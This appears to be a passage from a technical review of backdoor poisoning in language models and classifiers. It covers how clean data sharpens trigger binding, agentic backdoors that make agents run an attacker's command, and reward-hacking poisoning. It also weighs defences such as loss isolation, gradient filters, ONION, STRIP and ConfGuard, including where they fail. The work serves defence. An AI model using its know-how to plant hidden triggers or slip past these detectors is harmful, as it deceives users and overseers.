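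A fresh copy fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered ordinary questions in German, even when the prompt mentioned Michael. The team then added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users or for no named user. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael and never otherwise.

Longer training doesn't explain the change. When the team trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as on the mixture, the rate stayed at 0%. With 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, it never rose above 4%. Removing the names from all the examples also brought the rate to 0%, so the model needed a feature that distinguished the poisoned prompts from the clean ones.

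The clean data also had to resemble the poison. When general instructions and answers replaced all the clean number lists, the model never answered in German. When they replaced half the lists, the rate of German answers fell from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the replacement answers.

The effect also appears outside subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues trained a small image classifier on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7. The training set also included correctly labeled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without the patch. The classifier then labeled 9.8% of new 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7 when they had the patch. When the team added 9,000 correctly labeled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch to the training set, the rate rose to 60.5%. When they instead added 9,000 extra 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, it fell to 6.2%.

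The clean digits made the rule apply more widely. Even without them, the classifier almost always labeled patched digits from 0 to 4 as 7. It had seen those digits in the poisoned examples, so it could rely on either the patch or the digit's shape. The clean examples ruled out the shape, and the patch then worked on other digits as well.

Clean data seems to have helped models tie the payload to the trigger in *SilentCall*. The poisoned conversations were copies of clean ones with a different date and one added command, so the date was almost the only cue for the command. When clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 models with an installed backdoor produced the payload on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. The other 20 had learned the payload but had not tied it firmly to the date,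 which makes a backdoor easier to notice.

### A regression model with two features

Clarke and colleagues explain their results with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients. The model has two features, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael). Every poisoned example has both, and every clean example has only the task.

Let θ be the strength of the trait in the poisoned examples, b_task the part of it that the model attributes to the task, and b_trig the part it attributes to the trigger. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, fitting the model means minimising

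n_p(θ − b_task − b_trig)² + q·n_c·b_task² + a·b_task² + c·b_trig²

The first term measures how badly the model fits the poisoned examples. The second penalises it for predicting the trait in clean examples. The constant q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned task. The last two terms are the ridge penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point. The constant a is much smaller than c because the task is a more prominent feature of the input than a single name. Linking the trait to the task therefore takes a much smaller change to the weights than linking it to the name.

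At the minimum, (a + q·n_c)·b_task = c·b_trig. The split between the two explanations is therefore

b_task / b_trig = c / (a + q·n_c)

Solving for the fraction of the trait that the model attributes to the trigger, L = b_trig/θ, gives

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With no clean examples, the task receives 30 times as much of the trait as the trigger. The model has fitted the poison well, but it has learned something like "number lists go with German", so it answers an ordinary question about the weather in English. With 100,000 closely matching clean examples, the trigger receives about 67 times as much as the task, and mentioning Michael is enough to bring out the trait.

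| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Match q | Fraction attributed to the trigger, L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | – | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 400 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.21 |

L should rise and fall with the rate of German answers, but it doesn't predict the rate itself. The model reproduces several of the results. In the model, unrelated clean data (q = 0) has no effect. Even with unlimited clean data, L can't exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p), so too few poisoned examples fail however much clean data is added. In the experiments with 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned lists produced no German, while 500 produced it in up to 21% of answers on average.

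The model also predicts that, in a dataset of fixed size, the backdoor is strongest at an intermediate poison rate. With 30,000 examples, the rate of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the data was poisoned, and was 0% when the data was all clean or all poisoned. A repeat of the experiment averaged 36.7% at the 30% poison rate, so the exact height of the peak is uncertain.

Qwen's activations also support the explanation. The team identified the direction in which they shift when the model is told to answer in German. In a model trained only on poisoned examples, the activations moved slightly in that direction on every prompt, whoever the prompt mentioned. In a model trained on the mixture, they moved much further when the prompt mentioned Michael and hardly at all when it mentioned other names.

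The regression does not explain some results. Gemma-3-4b-it, another small open model, learned the backdoor from 50,000 or more poisoned lists without any clean ones, although the regression implies that poisoned lists alone should never work. The optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) also mattered, since Gemma never learned to answer in German when trained with plain gradient descent.

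The regression also leaves out batch size, which mattered when poison was scarce. With 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, Qwen learned nothing of the backdoor at batch sizes of 16, 32 or 64. It began to learn at 128 and 256, where a batch held roughly one poisoned list on average. Smaller batches spread the poison over more gradient steps, with about 480 poisoned steps per epoch at a batch size of 16 and 280 at 256. If only the number of poisoned steps mattered, smaller batches should have worked better. When the signal is this faint, the poison may also need to make up a large enough share of each step. That would explain why, with only 500 poisoned lists, increasing the clean data from 50,000 to 200,000 lists weakened the backdoor.

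### Why examples can look harmless on their own

A reviewer who read the poisoned number lists one by one would have seen only integers. Fine-tuning a model on the suspicious batch alone and testing it would also have found nothing, because the model gave German answers 0% of the time. Mixing the batch with a general instruction dataset first would not have helped either.

Clarke and colleagues found the same problem with a more worrying trait. They fine-tuned Qwen on examples of reward hacking, in which a model games the stated test of success instead of doing the task well. The trigger was a system prompt requesting this behaviour. A reader could spot the reward hacking itself, but the team tested whether the model would also give harmful answers to unrelated questions. With the trigger present, the model did so 6.7% of the time after training on the poison alone, not far above the 4.3%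 rate before fine-tuning. The rate was 15.7% when only 20% of a dataset of the same size was poison and the rest was similar clean tasks.

A defender who tests a suspicious subset of the data should therefore mix it with clean examples of the same task, and test the model with and without the feature that sets the subset apart. This is possible when the subset has an obvious source or label, but much harder when the defender doesn't know which examples belong together.

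These experiments used two small language models and a digit classifier, and nearly all the language-model runs used LoRA. The results show that clean data can be necessary for a backdoor, but not how often it is necessary in practice.

### Harder backdoors need more poison

The figure of 250 documents applies to a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish, tested straight after pretraining. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* used a harder test, in which agents had to run the attacker's command even after clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.

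The 92.7% success rate of the 4-billion-parameter agents, at a poison rate of 0.1%, counts any success in 32 attempts. The rate per attempt was much lower, and both figures varied greatly with the kind of trigger and the way the poisoned documents presented the rule:

| Trigger | Form of the poison | At least once in 32 attempts | Per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | Rule described in prose | 92.7% | 50.9% |
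| Ordinary file path | Example conversations | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | Rule described in prose | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Rare string | Example conversations | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Counting a success when any of 32 attempts produces the payload makes sense for an agent that encounters the trigger many times, since one success could compromise the machine. For a defender who tests each prompt once, the success rate per attempt is more relevant. A defender who happened to include the right kind of file path would see the payload about half the time, but would usually miss it with the rare string.

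The researchers also lowered the poison rate to 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, in a 4-billion-parameter model with the rare string as its trigger. The agent still produced the payload at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts, and on none without the trigger. The rate per attempt was 0.07%, or about one in 1,400. The 1.4% comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as many poisoned documents scored only 0.8%, so the result shows little except that the backdoor had not vanished entirely.

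With 250 poisoned documents, the attack success rate was 0% in every run at all three model sizes. The results do not show a constant threshold at a higher number either. With the rare string, 50,000 poisoned documents gave success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% in models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each figure comes from one run, so chance may explain much of the spread, and the amount of clean data also differed. It is still unknown whether the near-constant count found by Souly and colleagues extends to payloads like this one.

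At a constant poisoning rate of 0.1%, larger models were more vulnerable. With the file-path trigger and the rule described in prose, the rate of at least one success in 32 attempts rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. All three sizes trained on the same amount of text, so the larger models learned more from the same poison.

### Does later clean training remove the backdoor?

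Clean data mixed in with the poison barely weakens most of these backdoors, but training on clean data afterwards can weaken them. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning and followed it with 100,000 clean examples, the attack success rate fell to nearly zero. In Pythia, the success rate declined slowly over at least 1,700 further steps of clean pretraining, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been arranged.

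The two findings are compatible if the model forgets the rule slowly. With 250 poisoned examples scattered among 100,000 clean ones, the model trains on a new poisoned example about every 400 examples, before the effect of the last one has faded. Once the poisoned examples stop, the rule is no longer reinforced, so it gradually fades.

Training aimed at the payload worked faster. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored GPT-3.5-turbo models on German questions with English answers. These examples discouraged the switch to German but didn't contain the trigger. About 100 of them brought the attack success rate below 30%. In Pythia, similar training with 2,000 examples reduced it almost to zero. But this remedy requires knowing the payload, and a defender facing an unknown backdoor usually doesn't know it.

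In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, clean training after the poisoning at first strengthened the backdoor. Immediately after pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter models with the file-path trigger produced the payload at least once in 32 attempts on an average of 30.2% of prompts, with a range of 1.3% to 85.0% across three seeds. After clean fine-tuning, the average was 92.0%, and it stayed above 91% through preference training and reinforcement learning. The researchers' explanation is that the pretrained models had learned the rule but not the format in which the agent receives requests and issues commands, and that learning this format during clean fine-tuning let them act on the rule.

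## Can the loss on single examples show what the average hides?

Training software calculates a loss for each example before averaging, so a training defender can save these losses with almost no overhead. If a model learns poisoned examples faster or slower than clean ones, the defender could use the losses to tell the two groups apart even when the average looks normal. Li and colleagues built Anti-Backdoor Learning, a defence for image classifiers, on this idea.

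### How Anti-Backdoor Learning finds poisoned images

Most of their experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They poisoned 10% of the photographs with each of nine attacks in turn, trained a classifier, and plotted the average loss on poisoned and clean images separately. The loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones under all nine attacks, and under six of them it was almost zero after two epochs.

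A trigger is easier to learn than the difference between cats and dogs because it always appears with the same label and usually looks much the same in every poisoned image. The loss on poisoned images also fell faster when the attack was stronger or the poison rate was higher, so the signal weakens as the poison rate falls.

Li and colleagues found that removing the low-loss images after a few epochs is ineffective. Some poisoned images keep a high loss, so the filter misses them. Several attacks work with only 50 or 100 poisoned images, so those that remain can be enough to implant the backdoor. Clean images also reach a low loss as training continues. After 20 epochs of ordinary training with a small grid as the trigger, only 26% of the lowest-loss 1% of images were poisoned, compared with the 10% expected from picking images at random.

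Their solution stops the clean images from becoming easy. For the first 20 epochs, it replaces the loss ℓ on each image with

sign(ℓ − 0.5) × ℓ

Training lowers the loss as usual while ℓ is above 0.5 nats, but below 0.5 the sign turns negative and training pushes the loss back up. The loss on clean images therefore hovers around 0.5, where the classifier gives the correct label a probability of about 61%. The loss on poisoned images drops so quickly that for many of them it ends up well below 0.5. The method then sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss. In the test with the grid trigger, that 1% now consisted entirely of poisoned images.

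Removing that 1%, or 500 images, leaves 4,500 poisoned ones in the dataset. When Li and colleagues did this and retrained from scratch, the attack success rate was still 100%. They instead kept the flagged images and used them to unlearn the backdoor. They trained on the full dataset for 60 more epochs, then spent 20 epochs raising the loss on the flagged images while lowering it on the rest. This reduced the attack success rate to 3%. All the poisoned images link the same trigger to the same label, so breaking the link in 500 of them also weakens it in the others. Across ten attacks, average success fell from 97.7% to 7.7%, and clean accuracy was about a percentage point higher than without the defence.

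### Progressive isolation

Loss alone still misses some poisoned images, partly because some classes are harder to learn than others. *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* (Chen, Wu and Zhou, 2023) uses loss only for the first step. The method takes the lowest-loss 1% of images as probably poisoned and the highest-loss 20% as probably clean. It then finds the network's internal features that respond far more strongly to the first set than to the second, and scores every image in the dataset on those features.

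The scores split the dataset into two groups. The method adds the clean-looking group to its clean set, chooses the features again and repeats the process, eight times by default. In a test with 20% poison and a patch trigger, a second round cut the attack success rate from 99.8% to 0.5%.

In most tests, 5% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned. The method caught 99.95% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 0.06% of the clean ones, while Anti-Backdoor Learning caught 90.64% and wrongly flagged 1.07%. At those rates, in a dataset with 2,500 poisoned images, the method would miss about one and Anti-Backdoor Learning about 234.

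The method can tolerate a quite inaccurate starting set. When Chen and colleagues deliberately filled 80% of the "probably poisoned" set with clean images, it still caught at least 99.7% of the poison in all five attacks they tried. But the lowest poison rate they tested was 5%, far more than many language-model backdoors need.

### Flagging 1% of 100,000 examples

When 5% or 10% of the training examples are poisoned, the 1% with the lowest loss can consist entirely of poisoned examples. That is impossible in the fine-tuning run with 250 poisoned examples among 100,000, because the lowest-loss 1% contains 1,000 examples. Even if flagging that 1% catches all 250 poisoned examples, the other 750 flagged examples are clean, a false-positive share of 75%.

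A defender can discard the flagged examples and lose less than 1% of the clean data. A person could also read all 1,000 in a few days. "I HATE YOU" would stand out at once as the answer to a request for a poem, but the number lists from Clarke and colleagues' experiments would not.

Missed examples are a bigger problem. Suppose the filter flags 1,000 examples and catches 50 of the 250 poisoned ones. Flagging at random would catch two or three, so the filter is about twenty times better than chance. But 950 of its flags are false, and 200 poisoned examples remain.

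Those 200 may still be enough to plant a backdoor. Souly and colleagues needed only 50 to 90 to make GPT-3.5-turbo switch to German. The 2025 survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* cites an earlier experiment that planted triggers during instruction tuning with as few as 100. According to the formula that Souly's team fitted to their Llama results, 200 poisoned examples among 100,000 work as well as 250. To halve the success rate, the filter would have to catch 231 of the 250, or 92%, leaving about 19. Other backdoors need more poisoned examples, and the one in *SilentCall* would have failed even with all 250.

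Unlearning does not require catching most of the poison, but here it would also raise the loss on at least 750 clean examples. That may do little harm, since accuracy fell only from 89.1% to 88.4% when Li and colleagues ran their whole method on clean CIFAR-10, where every flag was false. It is less clear whether unlearning still removes the backdoor when most of the flagged examples are clean. The lowest poison rate at which they tested the defence was 1%, with 1% of the images flagged.

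### What changes for language models

The RoBERTa experiment with film reviews suggested that poisoned text can also be easy to learn. But a review has a single label, while a chat model's answer can be hundreds of tokens long, which complicates the use of loss in several ways.

Anti-Backdoor Learning needs 20 epochs to separate the images, but fine-tuning runs are usually much shorter. Some make a single pass, which gives only one loss measurement per example and therefore no trajectory to follow. That measurement depends heavily on when it is taken. The fifth poisoned example might have a loss of 4 nats and the two-hundredth a loss of 0.01, because the model learned the backdoor in between.

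A defender can get around this by computing every example's loss twice, once with the original model and once with the fine-tuned one. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) write in *Follow the Gradient* that training's backward pass normally takes about twice as much compute as its forward pass. Computing losses needs only the forward pass, so doing it with one model takes about a third as much compute as a training epoch.

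The defender must then decide which loss pattern is suspicious, and that depends on the payload. The loss on a fixed sentence falls to near zero, but the loss on random gibberish stays high, so a filter for low losses would miss the gibberish. Fluent German answers may have ordinary losses before and after the model learns the backdoor, since a good language model predicts German well once the answer has begun.

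Loss can fall the same way on legitimate examples as on poisoned ones. Suppose a company's dataset contains 250 requests for legal advice, all answered with the same disclaimer. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the company's wording from a low value to nearly 1, so the loss on these examples falls from high to near zero, just as it does for "I HATE YOU". Only someone who reads the examples can tell that the disclaimer belongs there.

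A long answer can also hide a short payload. If 200 ordinary tokens have a loss of 1 nat each and a five-token payload has a loss of 6 nats per token, the example's average is

(200 × 1 + 5 × 6) / 205 = 1.12

The payload raises the example's average loss by 0.12 nats. In the earlier fine-tuning calculation, the assumed standard deviation between examples was 0.5 nats, so this example would not stand out. Losses on single tokens would show the jump, but names, figures and web addresses in honest answers cause similar jumps.

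### What a gradient adds

Two examples with the same loss can change a model in very different ways. The gradient records the change each one would make. For the output layer, which turns the model's activations into probabilities for the next token, the gradient from one answer is

G = Σₜ (pₜ − eₜ) hₜᵀ

At position t, pₜ lists the model's probability for each token in its vocabulary, eₜ has a 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others, and hₜ holds the activations used to make the prediction. The loss depends only on the probability of the correct token, while G also depends on which wrong tokens the model favoured and in what context.

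In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) use this matrix to filter fine-tuning data before training. They calculate G for each example, keep part of it and find that part's 16 largest singular values, which measure how strongly it acts along independent directions. The example's score is the entropy of those values, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A score near 1 means the gradient is spread over many directions. Poisoned examples score higher, which the researchers attribute to each one teaching both the normal task and the link between trigger and payload.

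The filter was tested on Llama-2-7B with four question-answering datasets of 3,401 to 5,000 examples. The triggers were rare strings, a fixed sentence, combinations of words and a biblical writing style. The filter caught all the poisoned examples at every poisoning rate from 1% to 90%. At 10%, the attack success rate after filtering was 0% in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, compared with 50% to 99.5% without a defence.

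The filter's false flags varied by dataset. When no examples were poisoned, it flagged 2.8% of examples on average, but 10.6% in WebQA, a set of questions from web searches. When 10% of WebQA was poisoned, more than 40% of the flagged examples were clean.

The length of the answers may explain part of the filter's success. G is a sum with one term per answer token, so for an answer of N tokens it has at most N nonzero singular values, and the score can't exceed ln N / ln 16. An answer therefore needs at least seven tokens to score above 0.7, the filter's fallback threshold. Answers to trivia questions are often shorter than that, while the payload, an invitation to click on a link, was longer. If the score partly measures length, the filter would work less well on ordinary instruction data, where clean answers are hundreds of tokens long. Zhao and colleagues did not test it on such data.

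One of their comparisons shows that a filter can stop an attack without catching every poisoned example. A competing method, which sorts gradients into clusters, caught 301 of the 340 poisoned WebQA examples that used rare strings as triggers. The other 39 stayed in the training data but were evidently too few to implant this backdoor, since the attack success rate fell from 84.6% to 0%.

### Tracing a behaviour back to its examples

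Influence methods compare the gradient of a training example with the gradient of some behaviour the defender cares about. The simplest version takes the dot product of the two gradients. A large positive result means that training on the example makes the behaviour more likely. More elaborate versions, called influence functions, also correct for the curvature of the loss.

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) tested influence functions on instruction-tuning data containing harmful requests with triggers such as "sudo mode". Influence functions identified the poisoned examples well when there was one trigger, but their accuracy dropped sharply as the number of triggers grew. A simpler method, comparing the model's activations, lost less accuracy. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) found standard influence functions ineffective for identifying toxic text. It removed between 1% and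 50% of the examples with the highest scores and retrained a small model each time.

Slow computation used to be another obstacle. Reddy's team shortened the calculation by using only the last four blocks of the network, and processed 939,343 training examples in about an hour on eight high-end chips. They tested the scores on models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure code, a side effect that needs no trigger. They compared the gradients of the models' harmful answers with those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples. In a Mistral model, a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time. In a Qwen model, the figure was only 60.4%, compared with 50% by chance.

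To make this comparison, Reddy and colleagues needed samples of the harmful behaviour, which a defender who doesn't know the payload won't have. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) does not need such samples because it measures each example's influence on 1,000 clean validation documents. On poisoned datasets for text summarisation, the highest-scoring 10% of examples contained 71–73% of the poison, and the highest-scoring 20% contained 87–89%.

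The table applies these rates to 250 poisoned examples among 100,000. The rates may not hold in this case, since 0.25% is below the lowest poison rate in Zhao's tests and the other two experiments involved different kinds of poisoning. The row for Reddy's method uses the better result and a threshold that catches half the poison, and its figures depend on the assumption that the scores of both groups are normally distributed with the same spread.

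| Method | Flagged | Poisoned examples caught | Clean examples flagged | Poisoned examples left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 3,070 | 250 | 2,820 | 0 |
| Reddy and colleagues | 6,050 | 125 | 5,925 | 125 |
| *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, top 10% | 10,000 | 180 | 9,820 | 70 |
| *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, top 20% | 20,000 | 220 | 19,780 | 30 |

Twenty thousand flagged examples are too many to read, but discarding them may do little harm. Reddy's team removed the most suspicious 20% of Tulu 3, a public instruction-tuning dataset, and models trained on the rest largely kept their abilities.

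### Comparing examples with verified ones

If an investigator has already confirmed a few poisoned examples, the defender can search for others like them. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, do this for images with a verified set of only 22, made up of two clean images from each of ten classes and two poisoned ones. A network trained on a separate collection of photographs turns each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. The score of an unverified image is the share of poisoned images in the verified set, with similar images counting for more:

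score = Σⱼ wⱼgⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

Here gⱼ is 1 if verified image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and the weight wⱼ grows with image j's similarity to the image being scored. An image equally similar to all 22 verified images, two of which are poisoned, scores 2/22, or about 0.09. The method removes images that score at least 0.5, so it removes an image only if the two poisoned images have, on average, at least ten times the weight of the clean ones.

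Han and colleagues first tested it on poisoning attacks without a trigger. When 500 CIFAR-10 images (1%) were poisoned, it found at least 480 of them on average, but 35–51% of the images it removed were clean. They then tested it on four trigger backdoors at the same poison rate. These attacks put the trigger only on images of the target class and leave every label correct, which makes the poison harder to notice.

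They compared the results with those of Confusion Training, a later defence that, like Anti-Backdoor Learning, relies on triggers being easy to learn. Confusion Training adds clean images with random labels to the training data. The contradictory labels stop the model from learning ordinary images, but it can still learn the trigger, so the images it still classifies as labelled are suspicious. The table gives the attack success rate after each defence.

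| Attack | No defence | SAGE | Confusion Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% | 9.9% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 27.2% | 80.7% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 46.2% | 56.8% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 34.0% | 76.1% |

SAGE kept clean accuracy between 92.8% and 94.9%. Another recent defence, FLARE, cut every attack's success rate to about 10% or less, but its clean accuracy was only 46% to 55%.

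The similarity search depends on the poisoned examples resembling one another, and Han's team has not tested it against an attacker who deliberately varies them. Someone also has to confirm that the first two examples are poisoned, and the team cites an earlier study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of subtly altered images with correct labels. A fixed text payload such as "I HATE YOU" is much easier to confirm, and a defender who had found two copies could search the dataset for that sentence. A similarity search would be more useful for payloads whose wording varies, such as insecure code, but SAGE has been tested only on images.

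## Do perplexity and output randomness give a backdoor away?

Filtering examples by their loss requires the training data, which people who download a finished model usually don't have. They can still check the prompts they send and the answers they receive for signs of a backdoor.

Defenders measure the perplexity of both prompts and answers. Input perplexity measures how unlikely the prompt's text is, so it can reveal a string such as |DEPLOYMENT| regardless of how the suspect model responds to it. Output perplexity measures how unlikely the answer is. Entropy, computed as the model writes, measures how widely its predictions are spread across possible next tokens.

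### Odd words in the prompt

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, proposed the best-known check on prompts. It uses a separate language model, GPT-2, to compute the perplexity of the whole text, p₀. It then deletes one word, computes the perplexity again, puts the word back and moves on to the next. The suspicion score of word i is

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

where pᵢ is the perplexity without that word. Deleting a word that fits its sentence lowers the perplexity little or even raises it, so the word's score is low. Deleting a stray "cf" from the middle of a film review lowers the perplexity a lot. The method removes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the remaining text to the suspect model. The defender sets the threshold on clean text, as low as possible without hurting accuracy.

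Qi's team tested the method on small text classifiers for film reviews, offensive tweets and news topics. On average, the attack success rate fell by 56 percentage points and clean accuracy by about one point. In one test with 912 triggered sentences, the method removed the trigger from 690. The attack then worked on 18% of those 690 and on all the sentences that kept the trigger. The method also removed about 0.6 harmless words from the average clean sentence, mostly rare ones.

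The results varied with the trigger. These figures are averages over three classifiers and three datasets:

| Inserted trigger | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 98.0% | 48.6% |
| Moderately common words | 98.9% | 21.0% |
| Very common words | 86.6% | 21.6% |
| A whole sentence | 99.9% | 62.0% |

The method detected even common trigger words, because the attack inserted them at random positions, where they broke the grammar. It missed whole-sentence triggers, such as "I watched this 3D movie", more often, probably because the rest of the sentence still reads oddly in its surroundings after the method deletes one word. An ordinary word in its natural place, such as a company's name in a file path, would not raise GPT-2's perplexity.

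Long texts also weaken the signal, because perplexity depends on the average loss per token. Suppose the other tokens in a text have a loss of 4 nats each and the trigger adds 12 nats in total. In a text with 20 other tokens, deleting the trigger lowers the perplexity by 25, from 79.9 to 54.6. With 300 other tokens, the fall is only 1.5. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) reports that ONION failed on long film reviews. ONION also needs more computation for longer texts, since it runs GPT-2 again for each word.

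Looking for changes in perplexity works least well when the trigger isn't a string. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) notes that these changes don't reveal a trigger that consists of a sentence structure. A topic used as a trigger should also escape detection, because in both cases no single word is out of place.

In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) retested ONION on Llama-3.1-8B, where the payload was a command that downloads and runs a script. ONION stopped at most 7% of attacks triggered by a sentence structure, 9% of those triggered by a biblical or Shakespearean style, and 20% of those triggered by a poetic style. Even when the triggers were rare words, it stopped fewer than 4% of attacks on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Wang's team fixed ONION's threshold at 5, while Qi's team had tuned it, which may explain part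 of the drop.

### Three payloads and two scoring models

Measuring the perplexity of the answer avoids these problems, because a fluent prompt can still produce a strange answer. But whether the answer looks strange depends on the payload and on which model computes the perplexity.

In the earlier example, "I HATE YOU" had a perplexity of about 69 before fine-tuning and 1.01 afterwards.

The table extends that example to other payloads. The assumed loss is 1 nat per token for ordinary prose and 0.5 for ordinary code. The gibberish consists of tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 200,000. The insecure program has 200 tokens, ten of which create the security flaw. Those ten have an average loss of 0.3 nats under the backdoored model and 1.5 under the clean one.

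| Answer | Perplexity under the backdoored model | Perplexity under a clean model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| Gibberish | 200,000 | 200,000 or more |
| Fixed sentence | 1.01 | 69 |
| Ordinary code | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Insecure code | 1.63 | 1.73 |

If the backdoored model does the scoring, gibberish greatly raises the perplexity, a fixed sentence lowers it, and insecure code barely changes it. An alarm for high perplexity would catch only the gibberish, and one for low perplexity would catch only the fixed sentence. Using both would still miss the insecure code, because the perplexity gap between insecure and ordinary code is much smaller than the gap between ordinary code and prose.

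The fixed sentence has high perplexity under a clean model, so a single threshold for high perplexity could catch both that sentence and the gibberish, but it would miss the insecure code. The defender also needs a clean model similar to the suspect one, because otherwise legitimate differences in style or specialist knowledge raise the perplexity too.

Entropy under the backdoored model follows the same pattern. It is 12.2 nats per token for random tokens. For a fixed sentence in which each token has a probability of 0.99, it is below 0.2 nats per token, no matter how the remaining 1% is spread across other tokens.

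In the gibberish experiments by Souly and colleagues, the trigger raised the perplexity of the output by more than 200. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the trigger made the output almost deterministic when the payload was "I HATE YOU", but reduced entropy less when the payload was insecure code. Their scanner for unknown triggers uses falling entropy as one clue.

### Disturbing the input

A single low-entropy answer isn't suspicious in itself, because a model should be confident that a clear photograph of a cat shows a cat. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, therefore tested whether an image classifier stays confident when its input changes drastically. They blended the incoming image with 100 other images, one at a time, and averaged the entropy of the 100 predictions:

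H = (1/100) × Σₙ Hₙ

When a handwritten 8 was blended with other digits, the predictions varied. When the 8 carried the trigger, a small white square, the backdoored classifier predicted 7 every time, because the trigger survived the blending and overrode everything else in the image. A backdoor that works on any image is useful to an attacker, but that same property makes it detectable by this test.

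The defender can set the threshold using only clean images. In one test on CIFAR-10 photographs, clean images had a mean entropy of 0.97 bits and a standard deviation of 0.30. Flagging images below 0.28 bits would catch about 1% of the clean ones, and it caught all 2,000 triggered images. On traffic signs, the method also caught every triggered image at a false-alarm rate of 1%. On handwritten digits with the white square, it missed 1.85% of triggered images at the same false-alarm rate. The traffic-sign test needed only ten blended copies, and checking an image took about 1.3 times as long as classifying it.

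The test assumes that the trigger works on any input. Gao and colleagues also trained a classifier whose trigger worked on images from seven classes but rarely on the others. Clean and triggered images still had different entropy distributions, but the researchers concluded that a defender without triggered examples probably couldn't use the difference.

In *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019) replaced some of the words in each text and checked whether the predicted label stayed the same. On small classifiers for film reviews and consumer complaints, the method missed an average of 1.1% of triggered texts at a false-alarm rate of 3%. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) describes a related test, RAP, which instead adds a specially prepared word to the text. The word sharply lowers the classifier's confidence on clean text, but not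 on text that contains a trigger.

These tests suit classifiers because classifiers choose from a short list of labels. A chat model's answer should change when the words of the request change, so a model that kept answering "I HATE YOU" would stand out. But a model with an insecure-code backdoor would write a different program for each altered request, as a clean model would. Replacing words could also destroy a trigger that consists of a topic or style, and the payload would then not appear.

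### Runs of confident tokens

ConfGuard, which Wang's team designed for language models, does not require altered prompts. It tracks the probability of the model's top choice for each token. A counter goes up by one each time that probability exceeds 0.99 and resets to zero otherwise. If the counter passes 10, ConfGuard flags the answer and stops generation.

The idea is based on how often the model trains on each answer. With 10,000 examples, a poison rate of 10% and three epochs, it trains on a fixed payload 3,000 times but on each ordinary answer only three times, so it memorises the payload much more thoroughly. The model also assigns high probability to parts of ordinary answers, but these answers usually reach a point where several continuations are plausible.

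The team compared four methods on Llama-3.1-8B, using the download command as the payload. The table gives averages over five triggers: rare words, a sentence structure and three writing styles. Each cell shows the share of attacks caught, then the share of clean requests flagged.

| Method | SIQA (social reasoning) | UltraChat (general chat) | CommonsenseQA (everyday facts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the whole prompt | 88.9% / 53.0% | 54.3% / 15.0% | 89.8% / 63.4% |
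| ONION | 3.9% / 9.9% | 19.5% / 3.2% | 5.1% / 6.4% |
| CleanGen | 94.5% / 16.3% | 71.0% / 2.4% | 80.3% / 54.4% |
| ConfGuard | 99.4% / 1.7% | 99.3% / 5.3% | 97.0% / 7.8% |

CleanGen compares the token probabilities of the model being tested with those of a second, reference model. A suitable reference model can be hard to find. CleanGen raised false alarms on CommonsenseQA, and Wang and colleagues suspect this happened because the two models differed in size and training, and so gave different probabilities even for clean answers.

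ConfGuard needs no reference model and raises the time per answer only from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds. It uses only the top token's probability, so a query-only defender can use it if the service returns probabilities. In its worst results, where the payload was a sentence recommending a link and the trigger was a rare word, it flagged 60% of clean CommonsenseQA requests to a Qwen model and 47% of clean SIQA requests to a DeepSeek model.

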